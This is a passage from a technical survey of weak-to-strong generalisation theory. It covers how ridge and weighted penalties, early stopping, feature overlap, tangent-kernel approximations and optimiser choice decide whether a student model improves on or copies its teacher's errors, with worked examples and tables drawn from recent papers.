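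No ridge penalty can retain the information that the minimum-norm student loses. The opposing claim, as Zeinalpour and Najafi also describe it, is that a regularised student would have retained it. But the ridge student's weights are also a weighted sum of its inputs, so at every penalty it loses any part of the teacher's weight vector that is orthogonal to all of them. A positive penalty only shrinks the part that remains. This can help in the equal-variance model because that part still contains too much error.

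### Penalties weighted by direction

A ridge penalty penalises weight equally in every direction. A weighted penalty can be smaller in directions where the true weights are expected to be large. If the true weight along direction i has a typical squared size of $b_i$ and the label noise has variance σ², the ideal penalty for Gaussian weights and noise is $\sigma^2/b_i$ along that direction. In 2020, Wu and Xu studied the best choice of penalty weights for models with more features than examples. The ideal penalty is hard to set in practice because the $b_i$ are unknown.

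Moniri and Hassani assume that pretraining has supplied this knowledge. Their student has learned one direction that has correlation ζ with the true weight vector, and there is almost no penalty on weight along that direction. They point out that this is equivalent to stretching the features along the learned direction and then applying an ordinary penalty. This is the effect of feature scale described earlier, with a penalty added.

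Such a student can improve even on a teacher with the best possible ridge penalty. With that penalty, the teacher above has an error of 0.24 and is 84% accurate. If ζ is 0.98 and the student has unlimited weak labels and its own best penalty, Moniri and Hassani's formula gives the student an error of about 0.09, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%.

Unlike the unweighted penalty, the weighted penalty raises the student's accuracy, because it separates the truth from the teacher's errors instead of shrinking them together. The advantage depends on ζ. In the paper's simulations with 2,000 weak labels, students with a low ζ did not do better than the teacher at any penalty.

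### Ridge and scaling laws

A student's error may also fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows. A scaling law describes how quickly the error falls, usually as a power of the number of examples. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the teacher's and student's exponents in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*. In their setting, each model has its own random features and ridge penalty, and the variances and true weights follow power laws.

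If the teacher's penalty and number of features are already the best possible, the student can't improve the exponent. If they aren't, and the teacher's error is mostly fitted noise, the student can always get a better exponent with a suitable penalty and number of features. If the error is mostly signal that the teacher failed to learn, the student can do so only in some cases.

The student can sometimes reach the best exponent any method could achieve even if the teacher's error never falls to zero, as with a teacher whose overfitting is tempered. If the teacher's remaining error behaves like noise in the weak labels, a student with enough labels and the right penalty can average it out.

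Wu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Ildiz and colleagues, who found that a student without a penalty can benefit from a teacher's labels but can't improve the scaling law. The earlier result fits Zeinalpour and Najafi's power-law model, where the student's error settles at a fixed fraction of its teacher's.

### Early stopping with unlimited weak labels

Early stopping can let a student outperform its teacher even when the student has unlimited weak labels and could copy the teacher exactly. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, prove this for two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. The teacher is the best predictor that its limited number of units allows. The student has infinitely many units, starts from zero and trains on the teacher's outputs by gradient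 flow.

With unlimited labels, the student learns each feature direction separately. After training time t, it has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the teacher's coefficient along a direction of variance λ. This is the third rule in the first table, with the variance of the inputs in place of an eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. As t grows, the fraction approaches 1 in every direction, and the student converges to a copy of its teacher.

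The size of the possible gain follows from a property of the best predictor, which is that its error is uncorrelated with its output. Let the true output have variance 1 and let the teacher's squared error be L. The teacher's output then has variance 1 − L. It consists of the true output multiplied by 1 − L and an unrelated part of variance L(1 − L). Its error splits accordingly:

$$L = L^2 + L(1-L).$$

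The first term is shrinkage and the second is contamination. If the truth lies in a single high-variance direction and the contamination lies in the tail, a student that stops training at the right time removes nearly all of the contamination. It can't undo the shrinkage, so its error is about L², where L is the teacher's error. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could have a student with an error of about 0.01.

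Medvedev and colleagues prove a result of this form for a linear network with k signal directions of variance 1 and a large tail. Up to logarithmic factors, the student's error is at most of order $kL^2$, where $L$ is the teacher's error. With one signal direction and a million tail directions, their scaling gives each tail direction a variance of 0.0001 and the teacher a width of 10,000 units. The teacher's error is then about 0.01, and the best student's is about 0.0001.

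The stopping time in this example doesn't have to be exact. By t = 10 the student has learned nearly all of the signal and about 0.1% of the teacher's weights in the tail. At t = 1,000 it has learned about 10% of those weights, and its error has only doubled, to about 0.0002. It comes close to copying its teacher only after tens of thousands of units of time.

For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the proved rate is slower. Medvedev and colleagues show that when the inputs lie on a sphere and the true function is an even polynomial, the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's goes to zero as the teacher gets wider. If the random features also behave like Gaussian ones (Gaussian universality), the student's error is of order $L^{1.49}$, up to logarithmic factors.

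In simulations with a linear target function, 32 input coordinates and 16,384 student units, the fitted exponent was 1.85, so the proved rate may well be pessimistic. Under that fit, a student trained by a teacher with an error of 0.2 has an error of about 0.06.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, close this gap for some truths, again assuming Gaussian universality. They take the truth to be a spherical harmonic of degree k, which is a polynomial pattern of a single degree on the sphere. With $d_0$ input coordinates and a teacher of width $N_T$ well above $d_0^k$, the two errors are of order

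$$E_{\text{teacher}} \asymp \frac{d_0^k}{N_T}, \qquad E_{\text{student}} \asymp \left(\frac{d_0^k}{N_T}\right)^2 .$$

For a linear truth (k = 1), 100 input coordinates and a teacher of width 10,000, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants. A teacher much narrower than $d_0^k$ hardly learns the truth, and the order of the student's error doesn't improve.

The result depends on the truth having a single degree. Feature directions of the same degree have the same variance, so the student learns them at the same time. If the truth combines several degrees, the higher ones need longer training, and by then the student may have copied some of the teacher's errors along other directions. Oliveira and Paquette give examples in which the student still improves on its teacher, but by less than the square, because no single stopping time suits every part of the truth.

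Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least of order L², where L is the teacher's error, whatever the stopping time. The bound holds for any random features, provided the teacher is the best predictor its own features allow. Under that condition, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. This is compatible with Wu and Sahai's result, in which the student succeeds with a teacher close to chance, for two reasons. Their teacher isn't the best predictor its features allow, because it has fitted a limited number of labels exactly. They also measure accuracy, and when the truth lies in one direction, the remaining L² error consists entirely of shrinkage, which doesn't affect accuracy.

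Early stopping still requires choosing a stopping time without true labels. Checking the student against held-out weak labels measures its agreement with the teacher. With unlimited labels, this agreement improves until the student is a perfect copy, so using the check to choose a stopping time would mean never stopping early. With limited labels, the check can work. For example, teacher A's students keep so little of its tail error that the student closest to the truth is also roughly the closest to the teacher's labels. For teacher B, the same check selects a student that copies B's error.

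### Stopping near the first step

Wu and Sahai repeated their simulations with a much simpler rule, which averages the training inputs of a class to get the weights. The first step of gradient descent from zero does much the same, since it sets the weights to a multiple of $X^\top y$, the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels. When the teacher had n = 50 true labels, averaging did considerably better than interpolation.

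Interpolation and averaging have the same thresholds in Wu and Sahai's large-n theory. In that regime the student retains a vanishing share of the signal, the Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and applying its inverse barely changes the direction of the weights. This isn't yet true at n = 50. For the student in the first row of their simulations, mλ is between 0.5 and 1.6 times κ over the range of m they tried. The interpolator then shrinks the signal but not the noise it memorises, so its contamination from the tail, relative to the signal, is about 1.5 to 2.6 times as large as under averaging.

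The comparison doesn't isolate the student's training rule, because Wu and Sahai also trained the teachers by averaging, which may have given the students better labels. Averaging is also at a disadvantage when there are many high-variance directions, because it doesn't correct for chance overlaps between them, whereas interpolation and mild penalties do.

With hard labels, the gradient of the logistic loss at zero weights is a multiple of $X^\top y$, as it is for squared loss, so the choice between the two losses hardly matters early in training. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) examines longer training with logistic loss on ordinary noisy labels. If the labels follow a logistic model and training stops at the best moment, both the logistic loss and the classification error approach their lowest possible values as the sample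 grows. In the paper's simulations, both rose again once training entered the interpolation regime. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite Geng and colleagues (2026) for a related effect in weak-to-strong learning, where the student trains with logistic loss for a finite time.

In a nonlinear model, early stopping can let the student correct its teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that, with abundant weak labels, there is a time during training when the student network gives the true answer on every training input, including those the teacher labelled wrongly. Training until the student fits every weak label would remove these corrections, at least on the training inputs.

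Moniri and Hassani give a different reason for stopping early, which is to preserve what the student has already learned. In their nonlinear model, the target function combines an easy part and a hard part. The teacher learns only the easy part, while the student has already learned the hard part in pretraining. One gradient step on the teacher's labels is enough for the student to start learning the easy part without losing the hard one. They note that too much training on those labels could make it forget the hard part.

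*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) calls a student that stops early weaker than its teacher because it has trained less. The paper's theorem gives the student a lower error if it learns little in the tail, where the teacher's noise lies, and if the variances suit the task. A student with a larger network and better features can also be weak in this sense. Its advantage then comes from having fitted little of the labels, and further training on the same labels would remove it.

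## When the student reproduces the teacher's errors

A student imitates its teacher when it reproduces the teacher's errors along with the correct labels. A student with too few labels may also do badly, but it then makes mistakes of its own. The two failures need different remedies, because more weak labels can fix a shortage of labels but make imitation worse.

### Measuring imitation

With soft labels, the student's weights $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$ are linear in the labels. If the teacher's output is $t + e$, where $t$ is the truth and $e$ is the teacher's error, then the student is the sum of two predictors trained on the same inputs, one with labels $t$ and the other with labels $e$. Li and Cai (2026) base their analysis in *Accuracy Is Not Value* on this split. The split also holds for ridge regression, and for gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early, as long as the penalty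 or stopping time doesn't depend on the labels.

Let $\hat e$ be the output of the predictor trained on e alone. The share of the teacher's error that the student copies is then

$$c = \frac{E[e\,\hat e]}{E[e^2]},$$

where the averages are over new inputs. A value of 1 means that the student copies the error in full. For the two equally accurate teachers of the running example, c is about 0.01 for teacher A and 0.91 for teacher B. The remainder of $\hat e$ is contamination that doesn't follow the teacher's mistakes. With teacher A and a student that has one high-variance direction, $\hat e$ has a variance of about 0.02 on new inputs, of which copying accounts for only about 0.0001.

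For accuracy, c matters only relative to the survival S, the share of the truth that the student retains. When all the variances are equal, a small c does not help, because S is equally small.

The split doesn't work for hard labels, because the sign of $t + e$ isn't a sum of two labels. One can instead count how many of the teacher's wrong answers the student repeats, but it will repeat some by chance. On yes-or-no questions, a student that errs on 20% of inputs, independently of its teacher, repeats 20% of the teacher's mistakes.

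### Where copied errors come from

In the simplest case, the teacher's errors lie in directions that have high variance for the student, as with teacher B. The student's features don't cause its errors here, since the student would have been more than 99% accurate if trained on 100 true labels.

The student's features are the problem if the truth lies in the student's tail and the teacher's error lies in a high-variance direction. A better teacher would then hardly help, because even 100 true labels leave such a student close to chance, as in the earlier example. Training the same student on a few true labels can therefore distinguish this case from that of teacher B.

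The teacher's errors can also be correlated with the truth. Suppose the truth is $0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent coordinates of variance 1, and the teacher has learned only the first part. Its error, $-0.6u_2$, is negatively correlated with the truth, and its accuracy is about 80%. The weak labels contain no information about $u_2$, so changing the student's features can't supply the missing part, and the student stays at about 80% even if both directions have high variance in its features.

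An error that only scales the truth down is less serious, because copying it changes no signs. In the earlier example from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student copied only this part of the teacher's error.

### Spurious features

A spurious feature is correlated with the truth in the training data but does not determine it. For example, most photographs of one animal may have the same kind of background. A teacher that relies on such a feature makes errors that are correlated with the truth as long as the feature is. Whether its student does the same depends on the student's variances.

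Suppose the true output and the background feature have a correlation of 0.8, and the teacher's output is the background feature. The student trains on 100 of the teacher's soft labels. The true feature has variance 1, and there is the usual tail of 10,000 directions of variance 0.001. The table gives approximate accuracies for two students, first on new inputs with the same correlation and then on inputs where the background is unrelated to the true output.

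| | Correlation of 0.8 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80% | 50% |
| Student, background variance 1 | 82% | 55% |
| Student, background variance 0.001 | 97% | 97% |

The first student fits the labels mostly with the background feature. On inputs like the training data it even performs slightly better than its teacher, so a test on such inputs would not reveal the problem. The second student can use the true feature with a much smaller weight norm, so it fits the correlated part of the labels with that feature and memorises the rest in the tail.

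The second student needs the correlation between background and truth to hold in its own training inputs. Balancing those inputs as a precaution, so that the background is unrelated to the truth, would remove the only information about the truth in this teacher's labels. Either student would then do no better than chance.

### An unproved third regime

Wu and Sahai prove results about two regimes, success and guessing, in a model with two levels of variance. They conjecture that a third level would add a regime of "weak imitation". The teacher would put most of its weight on a direction in its own tail, and that direction would have an intermediate variance for the student. They expect the student to imitate the teacher when it has enough weak labels, but expect that it could still generalise with fewer, over a range of label counts that widens as the intermediate variance falls.

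They offer no proof, but the formula for the retained share, $m\lambda/(m\lambda+\kappa)$, suggests why the student might reproduce the teacher's errors. The student learns the truth once $m$ times the truth's variance is comparable with the implicit ridge $\kappa$. It learns the teacher's error once $m$ times the intermediate variance is comparable with $\kappa$, which takes more labels.

In the following example, the truth has variance 1 and the tail has a million directions of variance 0.001, so κ is 1,000. The teacher's error lies in one direction of variance 0.01 and is typically three times as large as the true output, so the teacher is only 60% accurate. The student trains on the teacher's soft labels.

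| Weak labels | Truth retained | Error copied | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 70% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 67% |
| 1,000,002 or more | 1 | 1 | 60% |

The accuracy rises and then falls back to the teacher's, as the conjecture predicts. Imitation explains only part of the decline, because at 10,000 labels about half of the contamination (measured as variance) comes from errors the student has memorised in the tail. The intermediate variance also matters, as expected. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.01, accuracy at 10,000 labels would already have fallen to 67%.

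This calculation uses approximate shares and soft labels at a single size. A proof of the conjecture would have to handle hard labels in the limit of large n. It would also have to specify how the teacher's and student's feature directions relate, which Wu and Sahai leave open.

### Overlap between the teacher's and student's features

So far the teacher's error has been given. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) derive it from noise in the true labels and ask how much of it reaches a student with different features. Each model's features occupy a low-dimensional subspace, of dimension $d_T$ for the teacher and $d_S$ for the student. The overlap $d_{TS}$ is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If every direction is either shared or entirely absent from the other model, $d_{TS}$ is the number of shared directions.

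Neither model has a penalty. But the student has more weak labels than dimensions, so it is a least-squares fit that averages over its labels, and it doesn't interpolate them. For jointly Gaussian features and label noise of variance σ², the parts of the two errors that come from the noise are

$$V_T = \frac{\sigma^2 d_T}{n-d_T-1}, \qquad V_S = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_T-1}\left[d_{TS} + \frac{d_S}{m}\,(d_T-d_{TS})\right].$$

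The teacher spreads its noise error over $d_T$ directions. The student completely copies the error along the directions it shares with the teacher, however many weak labels it has, because it can represent that error. The error along the other directions is independent of the student's features and acts as random noise. A fit with $d_S$ weights to $m$ labels retains a fraction $d_S/m$ of this noise, and that fraction approaches zero as $m$ grows.

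With $d_T = 200$, $d_S = 100$, 400 true labels and 2,000 weak labels, the student's noise error is about 10% of its teacher's when the overlap is 10 and about 48% when the overlap is 90. Training the strong model directly on the 400 true labels would give an error 33% as large as the teacher's. So at an overlap of 90, the student still improves on its teacher, but anyone with access to the true labels would do better to train the strong model on them directly.

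The formula describes only the error from noise, which Dong and colleagues assume dominates because both models can represent the truth almost exactly. It also measures the error on the same m inputs that the student trained on. On new inputs, when directions are either shared or absent, the fraction is $d_S/(m-d_S-1)$ instead of $d_S/m$. The difference is negligible with 2,000 labels. But with 150 labels and an overlap of 10, the formula gives the student about 68% of the teacher's noise error, while on new inputs the student would have about twice as much as the teacher.

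The simulations support the formula in the setting it assumes. Dong and colleagues used the dimensions above and averaged over 40 runs. With an overlap of 10, the student outperformed both its teacher and the strong model trained on true labels, given a moderate n and enough weak labels. With an overlap of 90, it outperformed only its teacher. When they lowered the noise until it was comparable to the representation error, the student sometimes did worse than its teacher.

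The evidence from real models is much weaker. In one experiment, a CLIP image model learned to estimate ages from photographs of faces, with labels from five ResNet teachers. Dong and colleagues report that PGR tended to be higher when the overlap was a smaller fraction of the teacher's dimension. But the student and teacher have different numbers of features, so Dong and colleagues applied a random rotation before comparing their subspaces. This rotation destroys any relation between the subspaces, and the expected overlap is then $d_S d_T/D$, where $D$ is a number of features.

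The published overlaps match this chance value closely. The student has dimension 443.

| Teacher | Dimension | D | Chance overlap | Published overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 194 | 512 | 167.9 | 167.64 |
| ResNet34 | 150 | 512 | 129.8 | 129.97 |
| ResNet50 | 522 | 768 | 301.1 | 301.06 |
| ResNet101 | 615 | 768 | 354.7 | 354.52 |
| ResNet152 | 589 | 768 | 339.7 | 339.90 |

The overlap is about 0.87 of the teacher's dimension for the two narrow teachers and 0.58 for the three wide ones, and this fraction depends only on D. The comparison therefore seems to show that the wider networks were more useful teachers, possibly for reasons unrelated to shared features. The overlaps for a second image task, on coloured digits, are also close to chance.

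Two other results from these tasks don't depend on the overlap and suggest that students do filter out errors their teachers learned from noisy labels. PGR rose when Dong and colleagues added random noise to the true ages, and it rose when they flipped more of the true digit labels. They also cite a 2025 study by Goel and others, which found in extensive experiments that students gain less from teachers more similar to themselves.

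### Predicting copied errors from representations

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies errors that come from the teacher's features rather than from noise. It compares a student trained on weak labels with the same student trained on true labels. The average squared difference between their outputs is the size of $\hat e$, the error the teacher passes on.

For each model, let G be the Gram matrix of the high-variance features on the m weakly labelled inputs, divided by m. With an explicit penalty β and an implicit ridge γ from the tail (both on the scale of G), define

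$$P = G\,\bigl(G + (\beta+\gamma) I\bigr)^{-1}.$$

This matrix keeps the patterns of outputs that the model can express through its high-variance features and shrinks the others, by the ridge rule from the previous section. If y is the column of true labels, the main theorem states that, for large samples, the size of $\hat e$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\bigl\|P_S\,(I-P_T)\,y\bigr\|^2 .$$

The factor $(I-P_T)y$ is the part of $y$ that the teacher fails to express. Multiplying it by $P_S$ keeps the part of this error that the student can express, which the student then reproduces.

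The theorem covers minimum-norm interpolation, which has no penalty, when the tail's Gram matrix is close enough to a multiple of the identity, as in the examples with many equal tail directions. If the tail is small but its Gram matrix lacks this form, the theorem requires a positive penalty. In both cases, it assumes the teacher has enough true labels to learn its high-variance directions accurately, which excludes most of the noise error that Dong and colleagues study.

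The two papers are compatible on whether a difference between teacher and student is good, because they describe different cases. Directions that only the teacher has are useful, because the student filters out errors along them. But if the truth uses directions that only the student has, the difference is a problem, because the weak labels omit part of what the student could have learned.

The true labels y are normally unavailable, so the paper instead uses the largest factor by which $P_S(I-P_T)$ can scale any label vector. This number bounds the copied error for the worst possible task. A single direction that the teacher lacks can bring it close to 1, even if the actual task doesn't involve that direction, so how well it predicts copied error has to be tested empirically.

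The paper tested it in three settings, each with one student and many teachers:

| Tasks | Student | Teachers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | linear layer only |
| Two ethics datasets | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | linear layer only |
| Three language datasets | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | whole model |

It reports a strong rank correlation between this number and the student's error in every setting. In the molecular tasks, some small teachers produced better students than larger ones did, and the number reflected this. Among the smaller language models, the number still correlated strongly with the student's error, although model size predicted it poorly.

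These results are encouraging, but the number is not ready to use as a test. Computing it requires choosing four settings, which control how many directions count as high-variance and how much shrinkage to assume. For the language models, the paper tuned these settings separately on each dataset and reported the best result, so some of the correlation may come from the tuning. The paper also mainly compares the number with model size and number of dimensions. A predictor can easily beat those and still rank teachers no better than the teachers' own accuracy would.

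### Is a more accurate teacher better?

A less accurate teacher can be the better choice, as a comparison of teacher A with a slightly modified teacher B shows. The modified teacher, C, makes the same kind of error as B, in a second direction of variance 1, but its error has a variance of only 0.25. Teacher A's error has variance 1 and lies in the tail. Each teacher trains a student on 100 soft labels, and each student has both high-variance directions and the usual tail.

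| | Teacher A | Teacher C |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's squared error | 1 | 0.25 |
| Teacher's accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Student's squared error | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Student's accuracy | 95% | 85% |

Although teacher C is better by both measures, its student is worse by both. C's student is always about as accurate as C, so C would have to be about 95% accurate for its student to match A's. The maxim fails here even though there is no explicit penalty and the students and the number of labels are the same.

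The maxim does hold in several cases. If two teachers make errors along the same directions, unrelated to the truth, the one with smaller errors produces the better student. When the variances are equal, the student's squared error is a constant plus m/d times its teacher's, so students rank in the same order as their teachers. The order is also the same when m is at least d and each student copies its teacher exactly. The maxim is least reliable where weak-to-strong learning works best, because a student that filters strongly removes much more of the error in some directions than in others.

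Li and Cai state the general rule for a student that has unlimited weak labels and no penalty but can't express every function. Split the teacher's error into a part that the student can express, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it can't, $e_{\text{out}}$. If A is the squared error that the student would have with unlimited true labels, then

$$E_{\text{student}} = A + E[e_{\text{in}}^2], \qquad \text{gain} = E[e_{\text{out}}^2] - A .$$

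The teacher's error is the sum of the two parts, so it doesn't show how large each part is. In one example, the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether the teachers' larger errors lie outside what the student can express.

Unlabelled inputs can't settle which world is the actual one, however many there are. Li and Cai show this with three independent random signs u, v and z, where the student can express only u and z. The first teacher outputs $2u+z+v$ and the second outputs $-2u+z-v$. The truth is either $\tfrac12 u+v$ or its negative, and nothing in the inputs or the teachers' outputs indicates which. If it is $\tfrac12 u+v$, the squared errors are:

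| | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| Second teacher | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

If the truth is the negative, the two rows swap, so a method without true labels can't do better than guessing which teacher to use.

The table also shows that the gain is a poor basis for choosing a teacher. The second teacher has the larger gain because so much of its error is a kind the student can't copy, but its student still has nearly twice the error of the first teacher's student.

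A few true labels may be enough to choose between candidate students. The difference between two candidates' squared errors depends on only one unknown number, the average product of the true label and the difference between their outputs. With k teachers, there are at most k − 1 unknown numbers, however many features the student has. The number of true labels needed to estimate them depends on the noise and on how much the candidates differ.

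## How far the linear theory applies to fine-tuned neural networks

The theorems describe a linear student on fixed features, but in a fully fine-tuned student every weight of a neural network can change. The linear theory carries over to such a student if four premises hold:

1. Fine-tuning changes the network so little that its output stays linear in a fixed set of features.
2. Training continues until the student fits the weak labels.
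3. Among the solutions that fit, the optimiser favours one with a small Euclidean norm.
4. The useful features exist before the weak labels arrive.

A linear probe, which is a new linear layer on top of a frozen network, satisfies the theory's premises about features by construction. Its training can still violate other premises if it stops early or uses an optimiser that favours a different norm.

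### Small changes and the tangent kernel

Let θ stand for all the weights of the network and θ₀ for their pretrained values. If training changes the weights only slightly, the output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the change in weights. The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ measures how strongly the output on $x$ responds to each weight. Its entries serve as the features, so a network with a billion weights has a billion features. The Gram matrix of these features, with entries $\nabla f(x_i;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x_j;\theta_0)$, is called the neural tangent kernel.

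If the approximation holds throughout training, the earlier results apply with two changes. The student fits the difference between the weak labels and the pretrained network's outputs, and the minimum-norm rule minimises the distance from θ₀ instead of the length of the weight vector.

A network with only two weights, a and b, and output $abx$ shows when the linear approximation works. Suppose training has to raise the output at x = 1 by 1. Starting from a = b = 10, a change of about 0.05 in each weight is enough. The gradient changes from (10, 10) to about (10.05, 10.05), so the features are nearly fixed. Starting from a = b = 0.1, the linear approximation predicts that each weight must change by 5, but the output reaches its target when both weights are about 1, after the features have grown about tenfold.

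Researchers call the first case lazy training and the second feature learning. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the lazy regime as unrepresentative of practice. That remark concerns networks that start from random weights. A pretrained network may start much closer to a solution and so need smaller changes to its weights.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested the approximation on language models across 14 tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023). Fine-tuning often behaved like learning with the tangent kernel when they phrased the task as predicting a missing word. This makes sense, because a pretrained model can already partly do such a task. But the result depends on the phrasing, and they focused on small training sets, so it doesn't establish that the approximation holds for fine-tuning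 in general.

Weak-to-strong experiments provide less direct evidence. Burns and colleagues saw similar trends with linear probes and with full fine-tuning, and *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that frozen representations predicted the errors of fully fine-tuned students. We would expect both results if the features barely changed during fine-tuning, but neither study measured whether they did.

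The approximation is simplest when the network gets a new output layer that starts at zero. The output is $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w$ is the new layer's weights and $\phi(x)$ is the list of features from the layer below. The gradient with respect to the weights inside $\phi$ is proportional to $w$, which starts at zero, so at first only the new layer learns, as in a linear probe. The rest of the network starts to change as $w$ grows, and how far it changes depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

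### Whether students fit the weak labels

Burns and colleagues trained their students for only a few epochs, or passes through the training data. In reward modelling, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then became less accurate well before the end of the first epoch. When student and teacher were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training.

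To measure the damage, they compared the final student with the student at its most accurate point during training, which they found with true labels. On the language tasks, stopping at that point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. In reward modelling it raised PGR by about 5. (They note that picking the best of many noisy measurements slightly overstates the benefit.)

Finding the best stopping point requires true labels, so it isn't a usable method. Stopping according to the weak labels is usable, but on the language tasks it left PGR about 10 points below the best stopping point, so it seems to capture only about a third of the benefit. The choice mattered less with the extra training term that rewards confidence. When the teacher and student differed greatly in size, the gap between the two ways of stopping was about 15 points under plain training and about 5 with the extra term.

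These numbers are for 2023 models. The student's accuracy fell during the first epoch, when every example was new to it, so repeated training on the same wrong labels can't explain the decline. The student must be learning errors that follow a pattern across examples. The earlier example of a teacher whose error had intermediate variance showed the same rise and fall as labels were added.

Early stopping is a second possible explanation. A student learns low-variance directions later than high-variance ones, so if the teacher's errors have lower variance than the truth, the student learns them later in training even if the number of labels is fixed. Within a single epoch, the numbers of training steps and labels rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

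The minimum-norm interpolator poorly describes a student partway through its first epoch. The formulas for gradient descent stopped at step t describe it better because they allow for part of each label to remain unfitted. They keep the preference for high-variance directions, so much of the linear account can hold without exact interpolation.

### The norm that the optimiser favours

Gradient descent from zero changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, which is why it reaches the minimum-norm solution. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. A weight with small gradients therefore changes about as fast as one with large gradients, and the weight vector can leave the span of the inputs.

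The example from the first section, with variances 9 and 1, shows how Adam differs from gradient descent. The student has one input, (3, 1), with the weak label 4, and gradient descent gives the weights (1.2, 0.4). Adam moves both weights by equal amounts, because the ratio between their gradients is constant and Adam removes it by dividing each gradient by a running estimate of its size. If its step size shrinks towards zero, Adam converges to (1, 1). Of all the weights that fit the label, these have the smallest maximum, and in this example they also happen to equal the teacher's weights.

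Adam's solution also depends on the choice of coordinates. The example assumes one weight for each feature direction. If the student has one weight for each of the two original, correlated features, then with the same label Adam reaches a different predictor, while gradient descent reaches the same one as before. The table gives the expected squared errors for the two equally likely inputs from the first section.

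| Input along the feature directions | Gradient descent | Adam, weights on feature directions | Adam, weights on original features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 1.48 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

The theorems on weak labels rely on rotating the coordinates to line up with the feature directions without changing what the student learns. This doesn't carry over to Adam, where the result depends on both the variances and how the network's own weights line up with the feature directions.

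Weight decay, which is often used with both optimisers, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so it doesn't favour the solution closest to the pretrained network either.

### Minimum-norm ReLU networks

For a network with several layers, the minimum-norm rule refers to the length of the vector of all its weights, and gradient descent may follow the rule only approximately. Town and colleagues study a two-layer ReLU network trained from very small initial weights by gradient flow on m orthonormal inputs.

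Earlier work had shown that training reaches the exact minimum-norm solution if the number of units is exponential in the number of examples, m, and that it misses this solution with high probability with fewer than about $2^m$ units, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$ for 64 examples. Town and colleagues prove that much narrower networks, with a width of order log m or more, still reach an interpolator whose squared norm is within a constant factor of the minimum.

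The minimum-norm network uses few units. If 32 labels are +1 and 32 are −1, one unit can fit all the positive labels and another all the negative ones, with a total squared norm of $4\sqrt{32}$, or about 23. A network with a separate unit for each example would have a squared norm of 128. In the analysis of Town and colleagues, units become active one at a time, and each fits another group of examples, so the loss stays nearly flat for long periods and then drops suddenly.

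However, a norm close to the minimum doesn't guarantee a predictor similar to the minimum-norm one. In the example with the single input (3, 1), the squared length of the teacher's weights is within a factor of 1.25 of the minimum, but a student that reached those weights would have a gain of zero. A constant factor in the norm can therefore determine whether the student improves on the teacher.

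Even an exact minimum-norm neural network may lack some of the good behaviour of the linear solution. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which replacing one training example leaves a network's predictions nearly unchanged. This property, called stability, matters for weak labels because it limits how much a single wrong label affects predictions on other inputs.

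A deep minimum-norm network is provably stable if its early layers are stable and the next layer is close to rank one, which means that it passes on essentially a single number. A constructed example shows that without such a layer, a minimum-norm network can be unstable even when its early layers are stable, so a small norm doesn't guarantee stability by itself.

El Harzli and colleagues assume an ideal procedure that returns the minimum-norm network. They also assume that a network with bounded weights can fit the data however many examples there are. Labels from a fixed teacher network may well meet this condition, but randomly flipped labels probably don't.

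A more basic objection is that the optimiser may hardly matter. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, cite experiments in which networks chosen at random among those that fit the training data predicted about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They prove that such a random interpolator has an error of exactly zero once the number of labels reaches

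$$p - p^* + 1,$$

where p is the number of weights and $p^*$ is the dimension of the set of weight settings that reproduce the function behind the labels. The theorem requires noiseless labels, smooth activation functions and a student that can represent that function.

When a student is trained on soft weak labels, the function that generates the labels is the teacher. Zero error in the theorem then means that the student imitates the teacher perfectly, so its gain is zero. The formula gives a number of labels beyond which this is true of almost every student that fits them. For a linear student the formula gives d + 1, in line with the earlier result that d labels are enough to determine the teacher's weights.

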